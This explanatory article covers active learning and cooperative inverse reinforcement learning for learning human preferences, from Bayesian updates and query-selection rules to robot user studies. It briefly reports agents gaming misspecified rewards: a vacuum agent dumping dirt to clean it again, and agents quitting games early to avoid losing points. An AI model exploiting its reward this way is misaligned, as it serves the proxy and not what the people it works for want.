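# Active learning and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning for eliciting human preferences during operation

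## How an agent can be unsure what a human wants

An AI agent that acts for a person rarely starts with a complete account of what that person wants. Active learning and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) are two related methods for learning more while the agent works. In active learning, the agent asks the questions whose answers it expects to be most informative. In CIRL, the human and the agent play a game in which both receive the same reward but only the human knows what earns it, so the human has a reason to teach and the agent has a reason to learn. Under either method, the agent assigns probabilities to the preferences the human might have and revises them as evidence arrives.

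*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name CIRL. It built on inverse reinforcement learning, a field that goes back to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell, a coauthor of the CIRL paper, and a 2000 paper by Russell and Andrew Ng.

### Reward functions and misspecification

Researchers usually represent what a human wants as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, higher for what the human values more. The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of decisions made in sequence. At each step the agent observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward. The world then moves to a new state, with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error search for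 a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

Somebody has to write the reward function, though, and they can get it wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example: if a vacuum-cleaning agent earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, repeatedly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists agents that piled up intermediate rewards without reaching the goal and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. In each case the agent optimised its reward successfully, but the reward function was wrong. The function the designer wrote is called a proxy reward. Misspecification is a gap between the objective the agent pursues and what the human wants, large enough to change the agent's behaviour.

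One remedy is to write the reward function more carefully. The other, which this section covers, is for the agent to treat the function as uncertain. Let $r_\theta$ be the human's reward function, where the reward parameter $\theta$ picks out one function from a family. The agent cannot observe $\theta$, so it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the possible values of $\theta$. The MDP then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a step-by-step decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. In a POMDP, an action can be useful for the reward it brings and for what the agent observes afterwards. A question to the human brings no reward by itself, so it is useful only if the answer leads the agent to act better.

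### Watching, asking and working together

An agent can try to infer what a human wants by watching them. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for the reward function that the human's recorded behaviour maximises. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell had two uses in mind: modelling how people and animals learn, and finding a reward function for building a capable agent. In a common version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as hours spent travelling and money spent. The algorithm looks for weights under which the best policy produces, on average, the same total of each feature as the human's behaviour.

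Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the extreme case of a reward of zero for everything, which makes any behaviour optimal. Kaufmann and colleagues add practical difficulties with learning from demonstrations: good demonstrations have to exist, the agent struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine.

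The agent can get around part of this by asking. A query is anything the agent does to get information about $\theta$. It can be a request for approval, a question in words or, most commonly in the research literature, a comparison. To learn from preference comparisons, the agent shows the human two options, records which one the human picks, and fits a reward function that scores the picked options higher. The human has to be able to judge the task but doesn't have to be able to perform it. The learning is active because the agent selects the comparisons. The *Glossary* of a Stanford textbook on preference learning contrasts a learner that selects its queries adaptively, to gain as much information as it can, with one that passively receives data. For example, an agent that wants to know how a traveller trades time against money learns little from offering two trains an hour apart at the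 same price, but more from offering a choice between a fast, expensive trip and a slow, cheap one.

In both arrangements so far, whether the agent watches the human's daily routine or asks questions, the human behaves as if the agent's learning made no difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with this when the aim is to help the human. The easier one is that the agent should not adopt the human's reward function as its own. An agent that sees somebody wanting coffee in the morning should fetch coffee for that person, not seek coffee for itself. Setting the agent's objective to maximize reward *for the human* solves this. The harder problem is that efficient behaviour is a poor way to teach. Somebody who makes coffee as fast as possible never shows the agent where the spare beans are, or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate. A person who knew that the agent was learning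 would show it those things, and the agent would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

In a third arrangement, called an assistance game or CIRL, both sides act knowing that the agent is learning. Suppose a traveller who cares mostly about cost can take one flight at her employer's expense. She would take it if nobody were watching. If she knows that an agent will use this choice to book her next ten trips, she may take the train instead, and an agent that expects her to reason this way can draw a much firmer conclusion from the train than a mere observer could. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that the change in the agent's belief depends on the human's whole policy, because the policy determines how likely each observed action was under each possible goal. In an earlier model by Fern and colleagues, the hidden-goal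 MDP, an agent also helps a human whose goal it cannot see, but the human is part of the environment and has no incentive to teach.

### A traveller with two possible preferences

The arithmetic behind all three arrangements is the same, and a small example is enough to show it. An agent books travel for a person who cares mainly about time or mainly about cost. From past experience with such people it starts with a probability of 0.6 on the time type and 0.4 on the cost type. Only two trips are on offer, and their rewards are:

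| | Time type (probability 0.6) | Cost type (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | 10 | 2 |
| Train | 3 | 8 |

Here $\theta$ has two values, "time" and "cost". If a designer guessed that travellers want speed and gave the agent the left-hand column as its objective, this proxy reward would be exactly right for six travellers in ten. The other four would get a trip worth 2 to them when one worth 8 was available.

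Now the agent asks: flight or train? To learn from the answer it needs a response model, an assumption about how likely each answer is for each value of $\theta$. If people always named the better option, one answer would settle the matter. But people misread questions, overlook things and change their minds, so researchers usually assume that the human is Boltzmann-rational: more likely to choose an option the better it is, with a parameter $\beta$ that sets how reliably. For two options,

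$$P(\text{flight}\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(\text{flight})}}{e^{\beta r_\theta(\text{flight})}+e^{\beta r_\theta(\text{train})}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,[\,r_\theta(\text{flight})-r_\theta(\text{train})\,]}}$$

With $\beta=0.2$, the time type, for whom the flight is 7 points better, answers "flight" with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.4})$, about 0.802. The cost type, for whom the flight is 6 points worse, gives that answer with probability $1/(1+e^{1.2})$, about 0.231. These travellers are fairly unreliable, since about one answer in five goes against the person's own interest.

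Bayes' rule does the rest. The agent multiplies the prior probability of each type by the probability that this type would have given the answer it received, then rescales so that the results add up to 1:

$$P(\text{time}\mid\text{``flight''})=\frac{0.6\times0.802}{0.6\times0.802+0.4\times0.231}=\frac{0.481}{0.574}\approx0.84$$

An answer of "flight" raises the probability of the time type from 0.6 to about 0.84. The probability of answering "train" is 0.198 for the time type and 0.769 for the other type, so that answer lowers the probability of the time type to about 0.28. The agent initially considered the time type more likely, and at this value of $\beta$ an answer of "train" is enough to reverse that.

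The result depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta=0$ the answers are uniformly random, so the belief stays at 0.6 whatever the traveller replies. At $\beta=1$ a single answer of "flight" raises it to 0.998. As $\beta$ approaches infinity, the answer becomes a hard constraint, and the agent rules out every value of $\theta$ under which the chosen option was not the best. The agent can't tell from the reply which $\beta$ is right, so it has to assume a value or estimate one from other evidence.

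Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, so adding 100 to both of the cost type's rewards changes no probability. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ also changes nothing. With $\beta$ absorbed into the scale of the rewards, the two-option formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can therefore identify reward differences but not absolute levels. An agent could ask this traveller to compare any number of trips and still not know whether she would rather have stayed at home, unless staying at home was one of the options.

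With two types, the agent can easily keep track of its whole belief. When $\theta$ stands for the weights of a neural network, exact updating is infeasible, so researchers often keep only the single value that best fits the answers. This discards the information the agent needs to notice that it is unsure. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a common remedy, which is to train several reward models and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty.

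### Other kinds of feedback

People reveal what they want in many ways besides answering a choice between two options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that most of these ways fit the same formula, provided that the agent's designer can fill in two blanks. One is the choice set: everything the human could have done instead. The other is what they call the grounding function, which translates each of those options into something the agent can score, namely a course of action. Write $C$ for the choice set and $\psi$ for the grounding function, and where $\psi$ picks out a single course of action the response model becomes

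$$P(c\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta r_\theta(\psi(c'))}}$$

Both blanks are easy to fill for a comparison, because the options are on the screen and each stands for itself. In other cases they take some thought. The table follows Jeon and colleagues' scheme but uses trips instead of trajectories.

| Feedback | What the human could have chosen | What each choice stands for |
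|---|---|---|
| Comparison | either of two trips | that trip |
| Demonstration | any trip the traveller could have booked herself | that trip |
| Correction | any change to the agent's itinerary | the itinerary after the change |
| Rating | thumbs up or thumbs down | up: the trip the agent booked; down: the trip the traveller expected |
| Switching the agent off | switching off or doing nothing | the plan as it stood at that moment; the plan carried through |
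| Instruction in words | any instruction she might have given | the average over all trips that fit it |
| Proxy reward | any reward function the designer might have written | the behaviour it produces in training |

The ratings row is surprising because a thumbs-down may not simply mean that the trip was bad. Jeon and colleagues point to experiments in which people rewarded and punished an agent according to how it did relative to their expectations. Suppose the agent books the flight when the traveller expected the train, and she gives a thumbs-down. On this reading she has compared the same two trips as before, and the agent's belief in the time type falls to 0.28, just as if she had answered "train". If she had expected something else, the same thumbs-down would have been different evidence. This is one reason to prefer comparisons, where the baseline is explicit. Kaufmann and colleagues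 find comparisons generally easier to give than ratings and less prone to inconsistency, though each one carries little information.

The scheme also helps an agent interpret instructions given in words. An agent could satisfy "Do not go into the water" by never moving. An agent that considers what else the human could have said will reject this reading, because a person who wanted it to stay put would have said so.

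A demonstration can be much more informative than a comparison, since the human has in effect picked one trip over every other trip available. But the agent has to guess what the alternatives were, which it doesn't have to do with a comparison. If the traveller booked the flight because the train had no seats left, the booking is no evidence about her type, yet an agent that assumes she could have taken either will update to 0.84.

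The agent can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods, if each piece is independent of the others given $\theta$. If a traveller picks the flight on two separate occasions, the belief rises to about 0.95. If the traveller picks the flight and then the train, the belief ends at 0.57, slightly below where it began, because a time type is somewhat less likely to take the train (giving up 7 points) than a cost type is to fly (giving up 6). The independence assumption is doubtful if the agent repeats its question a minute later and gets the same reply.

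Since all feedback types share one formula, an agent can also use it to choose which type to request. Jeon and colleagues had an agent pick the type with the highest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about $\theta$. In their test environments, demonstrations worked best at the start, when the agent knew little, and comparisons worked best later, for fine adjustment.

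### Labels in training and questions in operation

AI systems today get most of their human feedback before anyone uses them. The usual way to tune a language model to human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of the model's replies, and a reward model learns to predict their choices using the two-option formula above. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce replies that score well. Kaufmann and colleagues consider the method practical partly because the agent never has to wait for a human and the human need not be present all the time.

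A question asked during operation goes to the person the agent is serving, concerns the job at hand, and takes that person's time and attention while the work is paused. The agent therefore has to weigh the value of information, which is the improvement it can expect from acting after an answer instead of now, against the delay and the demand on the person.

Training labels cannot fully replace such questions, as the traveller example shows. Suppose that annotators are a mixture of the two types, 60% and 40%, and answer with the probabilities worked out above. About 57% of their answers then favour the flight. A single reward function fitted to these answers, without information about who gave them, puts the flight about 1.5 points ahead of the train. This matches neither type, since one prefers the flight by 7 points and the other prefers the train by 6. More labels would make the 1.5-point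 estimate more precise but no closer to either type's preference. Liu and colleagues list this sort of variation between annotators among the basic statistical problems of RLHF.

Another objection, made in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), is that training a model to produce single replies that annotators rate highly discourages it from asking clarifying questions or staying uncertain about the goal. This seems right for the usual set-up, in which annotators rate each reply immediately, before they can see whether a question helped. But the objection depends on how the ratings are collected, and it would be much weaker if annotators judged whole conversations.

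The line between training and operation is not always sharp. Jeon and colleagues imagine an agent that receives demonstrations in training and corrections during operation, before its human switches it off early. The agent uses all three to update a single belief about what the human wants. The line between training and operation matters less than whether new evidence can still change that belief.

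### What a study can report

A claim that a method "learns preferences better" can mean at least four things, none of which implies the next: the agent needed fewer queries, it estimated the reward function more accurately, it behaved better in new situations, or real people were happier with what it did.

The most common claim for active learning is that it needs fewer queries. According to slides for *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, the Stanford textbook by Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, well-chosen comparisons could save 80% of annotation costs. But the number of queries doesn't measure how hard each one is to answer. Ranking five trips, for example, provides more information than comparing two, but takes more effort.

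A more accurate estimate does not always change what the agent does. The traveller's second "flight" raises the agent's belief from 0.84 to 0.95, but the agent books the same ticket. Kaufmann and colleagues also note that researchers fit a reward function to comparisons but then use it to train a policy, and that this mismatch can produce poor policies.

Misspecification shows up mainly in new situations, because a proxy reward typically looks fine in the cases its designer had in mind. If a night coach appears among a traveller's options, an agent that has learned how she weighs hours against money has a basis for judging it, while an agent that has learned only that she prefers flights does not. Handling new situations does not strictly require an accurate estimate of the reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that what the agent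 learned will transfer if the training environments differ enough in how actions lead to new states, even though the data still leave the reward function partly undetermined.

Studies often do not measure whether real people are satisfied, though readers outside the field probably assume they do. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that so many studies test their algorithms on simulated feedback because human feedback is slow and variable. A user simulator, a program that stands in for the human, often answers according to the same response model that the agent assumes. Good results then show that the method works when that model is correct. People may depart from the model in ways that matter, for instance when they are still finding out what they want, as Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*.

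## Choosing which question to ask

An agent that can ask the traveller only a few questions has to choose them carefully. Most methods do this in a loop. The agent holds a belief over $\theta$, generates candidate queries, scores each one, asks the query with the highest score and uses the answer to update its belief with Bayes' rule. Methods differ most in the scoring rule, which is called an acquisition function.

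In robotics, where much of this work comes from, a candidate is usually a pair of trajectories. A trajectory is everything the agent does in one run of a task, such as a car's path through a lane change. The human watches both and picks one. The agent can compute a new pair by optimisation or choose one from a pool generated beforehand. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) used a pool of 500,000 random pairs in several experiments and searched all of them before each question.

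The agent looks only one answer ahead when it scores a question. Planning a whole sequence of questions, each depending on the earlier answers, is NP-hard and impractical for all but tiny problems. As a result, the agent undervalues a question whose main use is to prepare for a better one.

### Representing the belief

With two types of traveller, the belief is a single number, but it is usually more complicated. If the reward is a weighted sum of features such as hours, money and changes of train, then $\theta$ is a list of weights, and after a few answers the distribution over those weights has no convenient formula. Bıyık and colleagues represent it by samples. A random-walk procedure draws many possible lists of weights, favouring those that better explain the answers. Whenever the agent needs an average over its belief, it averages over the samples. It has to draw a new set after each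 update, while the human waits.

A weighted sum can't express every preference. If the traveller likes to arrive in mid-afternoon, for example, a weight on arrival time can only favour earlier trains or later ones. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by modelling the reward with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The model gives every trip an expected reward and a variance. It also gives trips with similar features similar rewards, so an answer about the 14:00 train changes the estimate for the 14:30. Comparisons can't determine the absolute level of a reward function, so the method fixes the reward of one arbitrary trip at zero. After an answer, the exact belief is no longer a Gaussian process, so the method replaces it with a Gaussian approximation centred on its most probable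 value. The method suits problems with a handful of features, because the computation becomes heavy as their number grows.

Neural networks can learn complicated reward functions without hand-picked features, but keeping a belief over their parameters takes a lot of memory and computation. Even a Gaussian belief needs a covariance for every pair of parameters, which means a table of 10 billion entries for a small network with 100,000 parameters. The usual substitute is an ensemble of separately trained networks, each of which serves as a sample. Each network has to learn from all the answers so far, so ten samples take about ten times as much training as one. Dropout uses a single network and randomly disables parts of it to get varied predictions, though researchers dispute how well this variation reflects uncertainty.

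Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, propose a method called PreferenceEKF that keeps the belief in a much smaller space. They first train the network in the ordinary way on a small warm-up set of comparisons and record the parameter values it passes through. From these they extract the few directions in which the parameters moved most. Every network they consider afterwards has the form

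$$\theta = Az+\theta_*$$

where $\theta_*$ is the result of the warm-up, the columns of $A$ are those directions, and $z$ is a short list of numbers. With 100 numbers in $z$, the covariance table has 10,000 entries instead of 10 billion.

The belief over $z$ is Gaussian, and the agent updates it with an extended Kalman filter, which treats each answer as a noisy measurement of the hidden quantity $z$. The filter replaces the curved response model with a straight-line approximation near the current estimate, so the update has an exact formula. The agent can then draw any number of networks from the belief without training each one separately.

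Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of representing uncertainty in neural networks, using standard datasets of simulated movement tasks. They report that it ran much faster than the others and needed as many comparisons or fewer. The policies trained on its reward functions were competitive with those from the other methods. Its clearest benefit is therefore speed, and there is weaker evidence that it leads to better behaviour.

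### Volume removal and the self-comparison

Once the agent has a belief, it can score questions. Sadigh and colleagues introduced an influential rule for trajectory comparisons in 2017, called volume removal. When the agent updated on the answer "flight", its probabilities added up to only 0.574 before rescaling. The missing 0.426 is the volume that the answer removes. The rule chooses the question that removes the most on average. Let $\bar P(q)$ be the probability that the agent currently gives to answer $q$, averaged over its belief. Then the score is

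$$V(Q)=\sum_{q\in Q}\bar P(q)\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[1-P(q\mid Q,\theta)\big]=1-\sum_{q\in Q}\bar P(q)^2$$

For two options, this is largest, at 0.5, when the agent considers both answers equally likely. There is little point in asking a question when the agent can already guess the answer. But the agent may be unable to guess either because it does not know what the human wants or because the human's answer is close to random, and volume removal does not distinguish between these cases.

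The extreme case is a question that offers the same trip twice, such as "flight or the same flight?". Either type of traveller picks the first option with probability 0.5, so each answer removes half the volume and the question gets the maximum score of 0.5, slightly above the 0.489 for "flight or train?". But the answer removes half from *both* types, so rescaling leaves the belief unchanged. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues proved that, under volume removal, a query made up only of copies of any single trajectory is a best possible query.

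Two-option questions have this problem only because the rule is applied to noisy answers. If people never made mistakes, each value of $\theta$ would either allow or rule out a given answer, and any volume removed would be removed permanently. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues suggest that the rule worked in practice because the search for the best question often stopped at a local optimum that happened to be a sensible question.

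### Information gain

Expected information gain repairs this by subtracting the part of the uncertainty that comes from the human's own unreliability:

$$I(\theta;q\mid Q)=H(q\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(q\mid Q,\theta)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term measures how unsure the agent is about the answer. The second measures how unsure it would still be, on average, if it knew $\theta$. The difference is how much the agent expects to learn about $\theta$ from the answer.

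For "flight or train?", the agent gives the two answers probabilities of 0.574 and 0.426, so the first term is 0.984 bits. If the agent knew the user's type, the answer would still have 0.717 bits of uncertainty for the time type and 0.781 bits for the cost type. The weighted average is 0.743 bits, so most of the uncertainty is noise that would remain even if the type were known, and the question yields only about 0.24 bits. For the self-comparison, both terms equal 1 bit and the gain is zero, the lowest possible value.

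With $M$ samples $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ from the belief, the agent can compute the same quantity as

$$I\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{i=1}^{M}P(q\mid Q,\theta_i)\,\log_2\frac{M\,P(q\mid Q,\theta_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}P(q\mid Q,\theta_j)}$$

The fraction compares how strongly one sample predicts an answer with the average across samples. When all samples make the same prediction, the logarithm is zero. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues note that this calculation takes the same order of computation as volume removal, so computation is not a reason to prefer volume removal.

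For a Gaussian process, the agent doesn't need samples at this step. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the expected rewards of the two options, $g$ the variance of the difference between their rewards, and $\sigma$ the size of the human's noise. The gain is approximately

$$I\approx h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2+g}}\right)\right)-m$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $h$ is the entropy of a two-way choice, and $m$ is a closed-form estimate of the human's own share of the uncertainty. The score is high where the expected rewards are close but the agent is very unsure of the difference, and it falls to zero where the two options are the same.

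Because the second term penalises questions whose answers would be close to random, information gain also favours questions that people can answer. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues give the example of a car that has narrowed its owner's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 miles per hour. A question chosen to halve that range would ask whether she prefers 24.9 or 25.1, which nobody can tell apart. Information gain scores this question close to zero and scores one with clearly different speeds higher. This depends on the response model correctly predicting what people find hard. If the model wrongly assumes that the traveller can easily compare two fare structures, the agent may ask her to do so.

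Neural reward models often use a simpler score, ensemble disagreement. Let $p_m(Q)$ be the $m$-th network's prediction that the human will pick the first option, and $\bar p(Q)$ the average of these predictions. The score is their variance:

$$D(Q)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(p_m(Q)-\bar p(Q)\big)^2$$

If the predictions are probabilities, the self-comparison again scores zero, because every network predicts 0.5. Zhou and Biyik describe a version that uses predicted labels, 0 or 1, so two networks count as completely opposed even if one gives an option a 51% chance of being preferred and the other gives it 49%. This version therefore again somewhat favors questions that are close calls.

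The table gives all three scores for the traveller. The disagreement score uses the two types in place of two networks, weighted by their probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The last row adds a question about seats. The agent considers window and aisle preferences equally likely and assumes she will answer without error.

| Question | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
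| Flight or train? | 0.489 | 0.24 | 0.078 |
| Flight or the same flight? | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Window or aisle? | 0.500 | 1 | 0.250 |

### Information that changes nothing

The seat question has a much higher information gain, 1 bit against 0.24. But suppose the right seat is worth half a point to her. The wrong trip loses her 6 or 7 points. Information gain measures how much the agent learns about $\theta$ and weights every part of $\theta$ equally, whether or not anything depends on it.

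One response is to score a question by how much the decision improves, which is the value of information. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, take a more general route. They argue that the agent needs to learn the reward function only up to behavioural equivalence, meaning that it can stop distinguishing between reward functions that would lead to the same behaviour. The designer supplies a function $f(\theta,\theta')$ that is high when two reward functions agree in the respects that matter. The agent then asks the question after which two reward functions drawn at random from its belief should agree best:

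$$\text{score}(Q)=\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\big[P(q\mid Q,\theta)\,P(q\mid Q,\theta')\,f(\theta,\theta')\big]}{\bar P(q)}$$

The agent takes the expectation over the belief it holds before asking, so it doesn't have to draw new samples for every possible answer to every candidate question.

For the traveller, let $f$ be 0 if two reward functions would lead the agent to book the same trip and −1 if they would lead it to book different ones. At present, two reward functions drawn from the belief lead to different trips with probability $2\times0.6\times0.4=0.48$. The seat question leaves this probability unchanged, while "flight or train?" lowers it to 0.33 on average, so the agent asks about the trip. A designer who also cares about seats can choose an $f$ that counts points lost.

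Ellis and colleagues tested the idea on agents that ask questions in one setting and act in another. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm learned where a patient wanted the spoon during feeding, and the reward function was then tested on a different make of arm. In another, the agent learned from comparisons of comments on a Reddit forum for veterinary questions, then judged comments from a philosophy forum. A third used artificial data, with ten of fifteen features distributed differently in the second setting. In all three, choosing questions by their rule produced reward functions that fitted the second setting better than choosing by information gain did.

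All the answers behind these results were simulated, including those about the Reddit comments, where the "human" was a random set of weights on measures such as readability and sentiment. The new rules were also evaluated on the same scores they were built to improve. This fairly tests whether the method does what it was designed to do, but the designer still has to know which respects matter and roughly which situations the agent will meet later. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent will skip questions it should have asked.

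### Asking several questions at once

Choosing one question at a time can be slow. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, measured how long an agent took to construct each question by optimising trajectories from scratch. It took 36 seconds in a driving simulation and 146 seconds in a swimming one. Few users would wait that long for each question. Choosing ten questions together from a ready-made pool reduced the time to about 3 seconds per question. Batches also let several people answer in parallel, if they share the same preferences.

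The ten highest-scoring questions tend to be near-copies of each other, so the agent can't simply ask those. "Flight or train on Monday?" and "flight or train on Tuesday?" may both score well, but the second adds little once the traveller has answered the first. The agent also can't check every combination, because there are about $2\times10^{16}$ ways to choose 10 questions from a shortlist of 200.

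Biyik, Anari and Sadigh tried several shortcuts. One groups similar questions into clusters and takes one from each. Another, called successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar questions on the list and drops the less informative one until ten remain. Their main method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours variety. In its simplest form, with information scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a similarity $S_{12}$ between 0 and 1, a batch of two questions gets a weight of

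$$s_1^2\,s_2^2\,(1-S_{12}^2)$$

Suppose the Monday and Tuesday questions each score 0.24 and have a similarity of 0.99. The pair's weight is about 0.00007. Pairing the Monday question with an unrelated one that scores only 0.10 gives a weight of 0.00058, nearly nine times as much. The agent builds its batch one question at a time, each time adding the one that raises the weight most.

In simulations with 100 random reward functions per task, this method learned fastest in four of five tasks, and successive elimination was best in the fifth. The simulated humans never made mistakes, although the agent assumed they might. When compared by elapsed time, the batch method was well ahead of both random questions and one-at-a-time selection over the first four minutes.

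The comparison by number of questions is harder to interpret. One-at-a-time selection did badly in two tasks, although it should do best because each question can take account of every earlier answer. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh attribute this to the optimisation, which failed to find good trajectories in those tasks, while the batch method only had to choose from its pool. So the two results are not evidence that batches are inherently better. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) reports a simpler test that removed this difficulty by letting the agent set the features directly. In that test, one-at-a-time selection came first, batches second and random questions last.

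Bıyık and Sadigh also proved a loose guarantee for two of their batch methods. With batches of ten, the agent is sure to remove 90% as much volume as the best possible strategy if it asks about 23 times as many questions. The proof assumes that nine questions in every batch contribute nothing. The guarantee also covers only volume removed, and an agent can remove plenty of volume without learning anything, as the self-comparison shows. Information gain has no comparable guarantee for choosing questions one at a time.

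### Studies with people

Simulated humans can't report that a question was confusing, so Bıyık, Losey and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether information gain produces easier questions by asking people. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated machine that tosses an object into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a physical Fetch robot, which has an arm on a wheeled base. In each task, people saw 30 questions in random order, half chosen by volume removal and half by information gain, without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the car and tossing tasks, they also reported fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart and preferred the behaviour that the agent had learned from information gain.

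Participants in the study first ranked the features of the task, a step meant to encourage consistent answers. People without this preparation might answer less reliably. The study supports information gain over volume removal, but it had no group that answered randomly chosen questions, so it doesn't show how much either method improves on random selection.

Another way to make questions easier is to let people say that two options are about equal. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues added this answer to the response model, with a parameter for the smallest difference that a person notices. In simulation, this change led to fewer wrong answers under both rules. It helped volume removal more, because a question that compares an option with itself now has a predictable answer and no longer gets the top score.

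The same group proved that an agent that chooses questions by information gain learns at least as much when it collects demonstrations before asking as when it collects them afterwards. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but the agent can choose better questions once it has seen one. This agrees with the finding by Jeon and colleagues that demonstrations help most at the start. In simulation, the effect of the order was consistent but small. Having a demonstration at all made a larger difference. One demonstration and 10 comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone in the driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 in a reaching task. However, in the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, three demonstrations gave worse results than one.

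Fifteen people then trained the physical robot to reach for a goal while keeping its arm low and away from an obstacle. Each person used two systems. One learned from five demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, and the other from one demonstration and 15 comparisons, chosen here by volume removal. People judged the second system better at the task, and more of them would choose to use it again. Some of the first system's failures illustrate misspecification. It had learned to give too much weight to avoiding the obstacle, which caused no visible problem in the training layout, but when the obstacle stood closer to the arm, the robot didn't try to reach the goal.

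People did not find the comparison system any easier to use, though. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and several participants complained about the wait. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues also mention later research on another drawback of well-chosen questions. An agent that asks only about what it doesn't know can seem to have learned nothing. The traveller who has said three times that she hates early starts may wonder why the agent keeps asking about connections.

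Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues included random questions in a study where ten people taught a Fetch robot a version of mini-golf. There were eight targets, and each person had privately scored them. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random questions as a test.

| Method | Correct predictions on test questions | Rating of the final shot (1 to 9) |
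|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

With the same reward model and the same number of questions, choosing the questions instead of asking at random raised accuracy by 12 percentage points and improved the shot. The study is small, with only 50 test answers in total, but it measured what the agent did as well as what it predicted. The agent in the last row used a weighted sum of speed and angle, which can favour only the edges of the range, so it could not aim at a target in the middle. Choosing questions well did not help this agent, whose reward functions didn't include the right one, and people liked its shots less than those of the agent that asked at random.

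The advantage over random questions also depends on how researchers test for it. In their simulations, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues spread the test trajectories evenly over the possible behaviours. If they had drawn the trajectories at random, most would have been dull, such as a car creeping back and forth. They warn that random questions could look as good as actively chosen ones, or better, in such a test, because random questions are also mostly about dull trajectories.

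In a study with no comparison method, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh had ten people answer 150 questions in each of two tasks, using successive elimination and volume removal. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for reasonable tosses. These numbers show that the procedure works with real answers, but they do not measure how many questions it saved. The answers also revealed differences in preferences that a designer might have missed. Although everyone had been told to aim for safe and efficient driving, one person preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road.

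### Active and random selection with large models

Results with neural networks are more mixed. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward networks and asked for comparisons of the short video clips on which the networks disagreed most. When they chose comparisons at random instead, the agent did better in some tasks. They had described their rule as a crude approximation, and the result suggests that disagreement between a few networks may be a poor guide to what the agent needs to know.

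Whether a selection rule helps also depends on who answers. *B-Pref*, a benchmark that Lee and colleagues released in 2021, replaces the perfect simulated human with several flawed ones. Some make mistakes, some skip questions and some give too much weight to the end of a clip. The team used the benchmark to compare query-selection rules and other design choices. A rule that seeks out close calls can work very well with a simulated human who never errs and much worse with one who errs mainly on close calls.

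For language models, results from 2026 are mixed. Oh and colleagues compared active with random selection in online preference optimisation, where a model learns from comparisons between new replies it produces during training. They found no consistent gain from active selection, which took about 20 times as long per cycle. Their models had up to 7 billion parameters, and automated judges supplied the preferences. However, *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a system for choosing which replies to label, reports gains, as does theoretical work on optimal label complexity.

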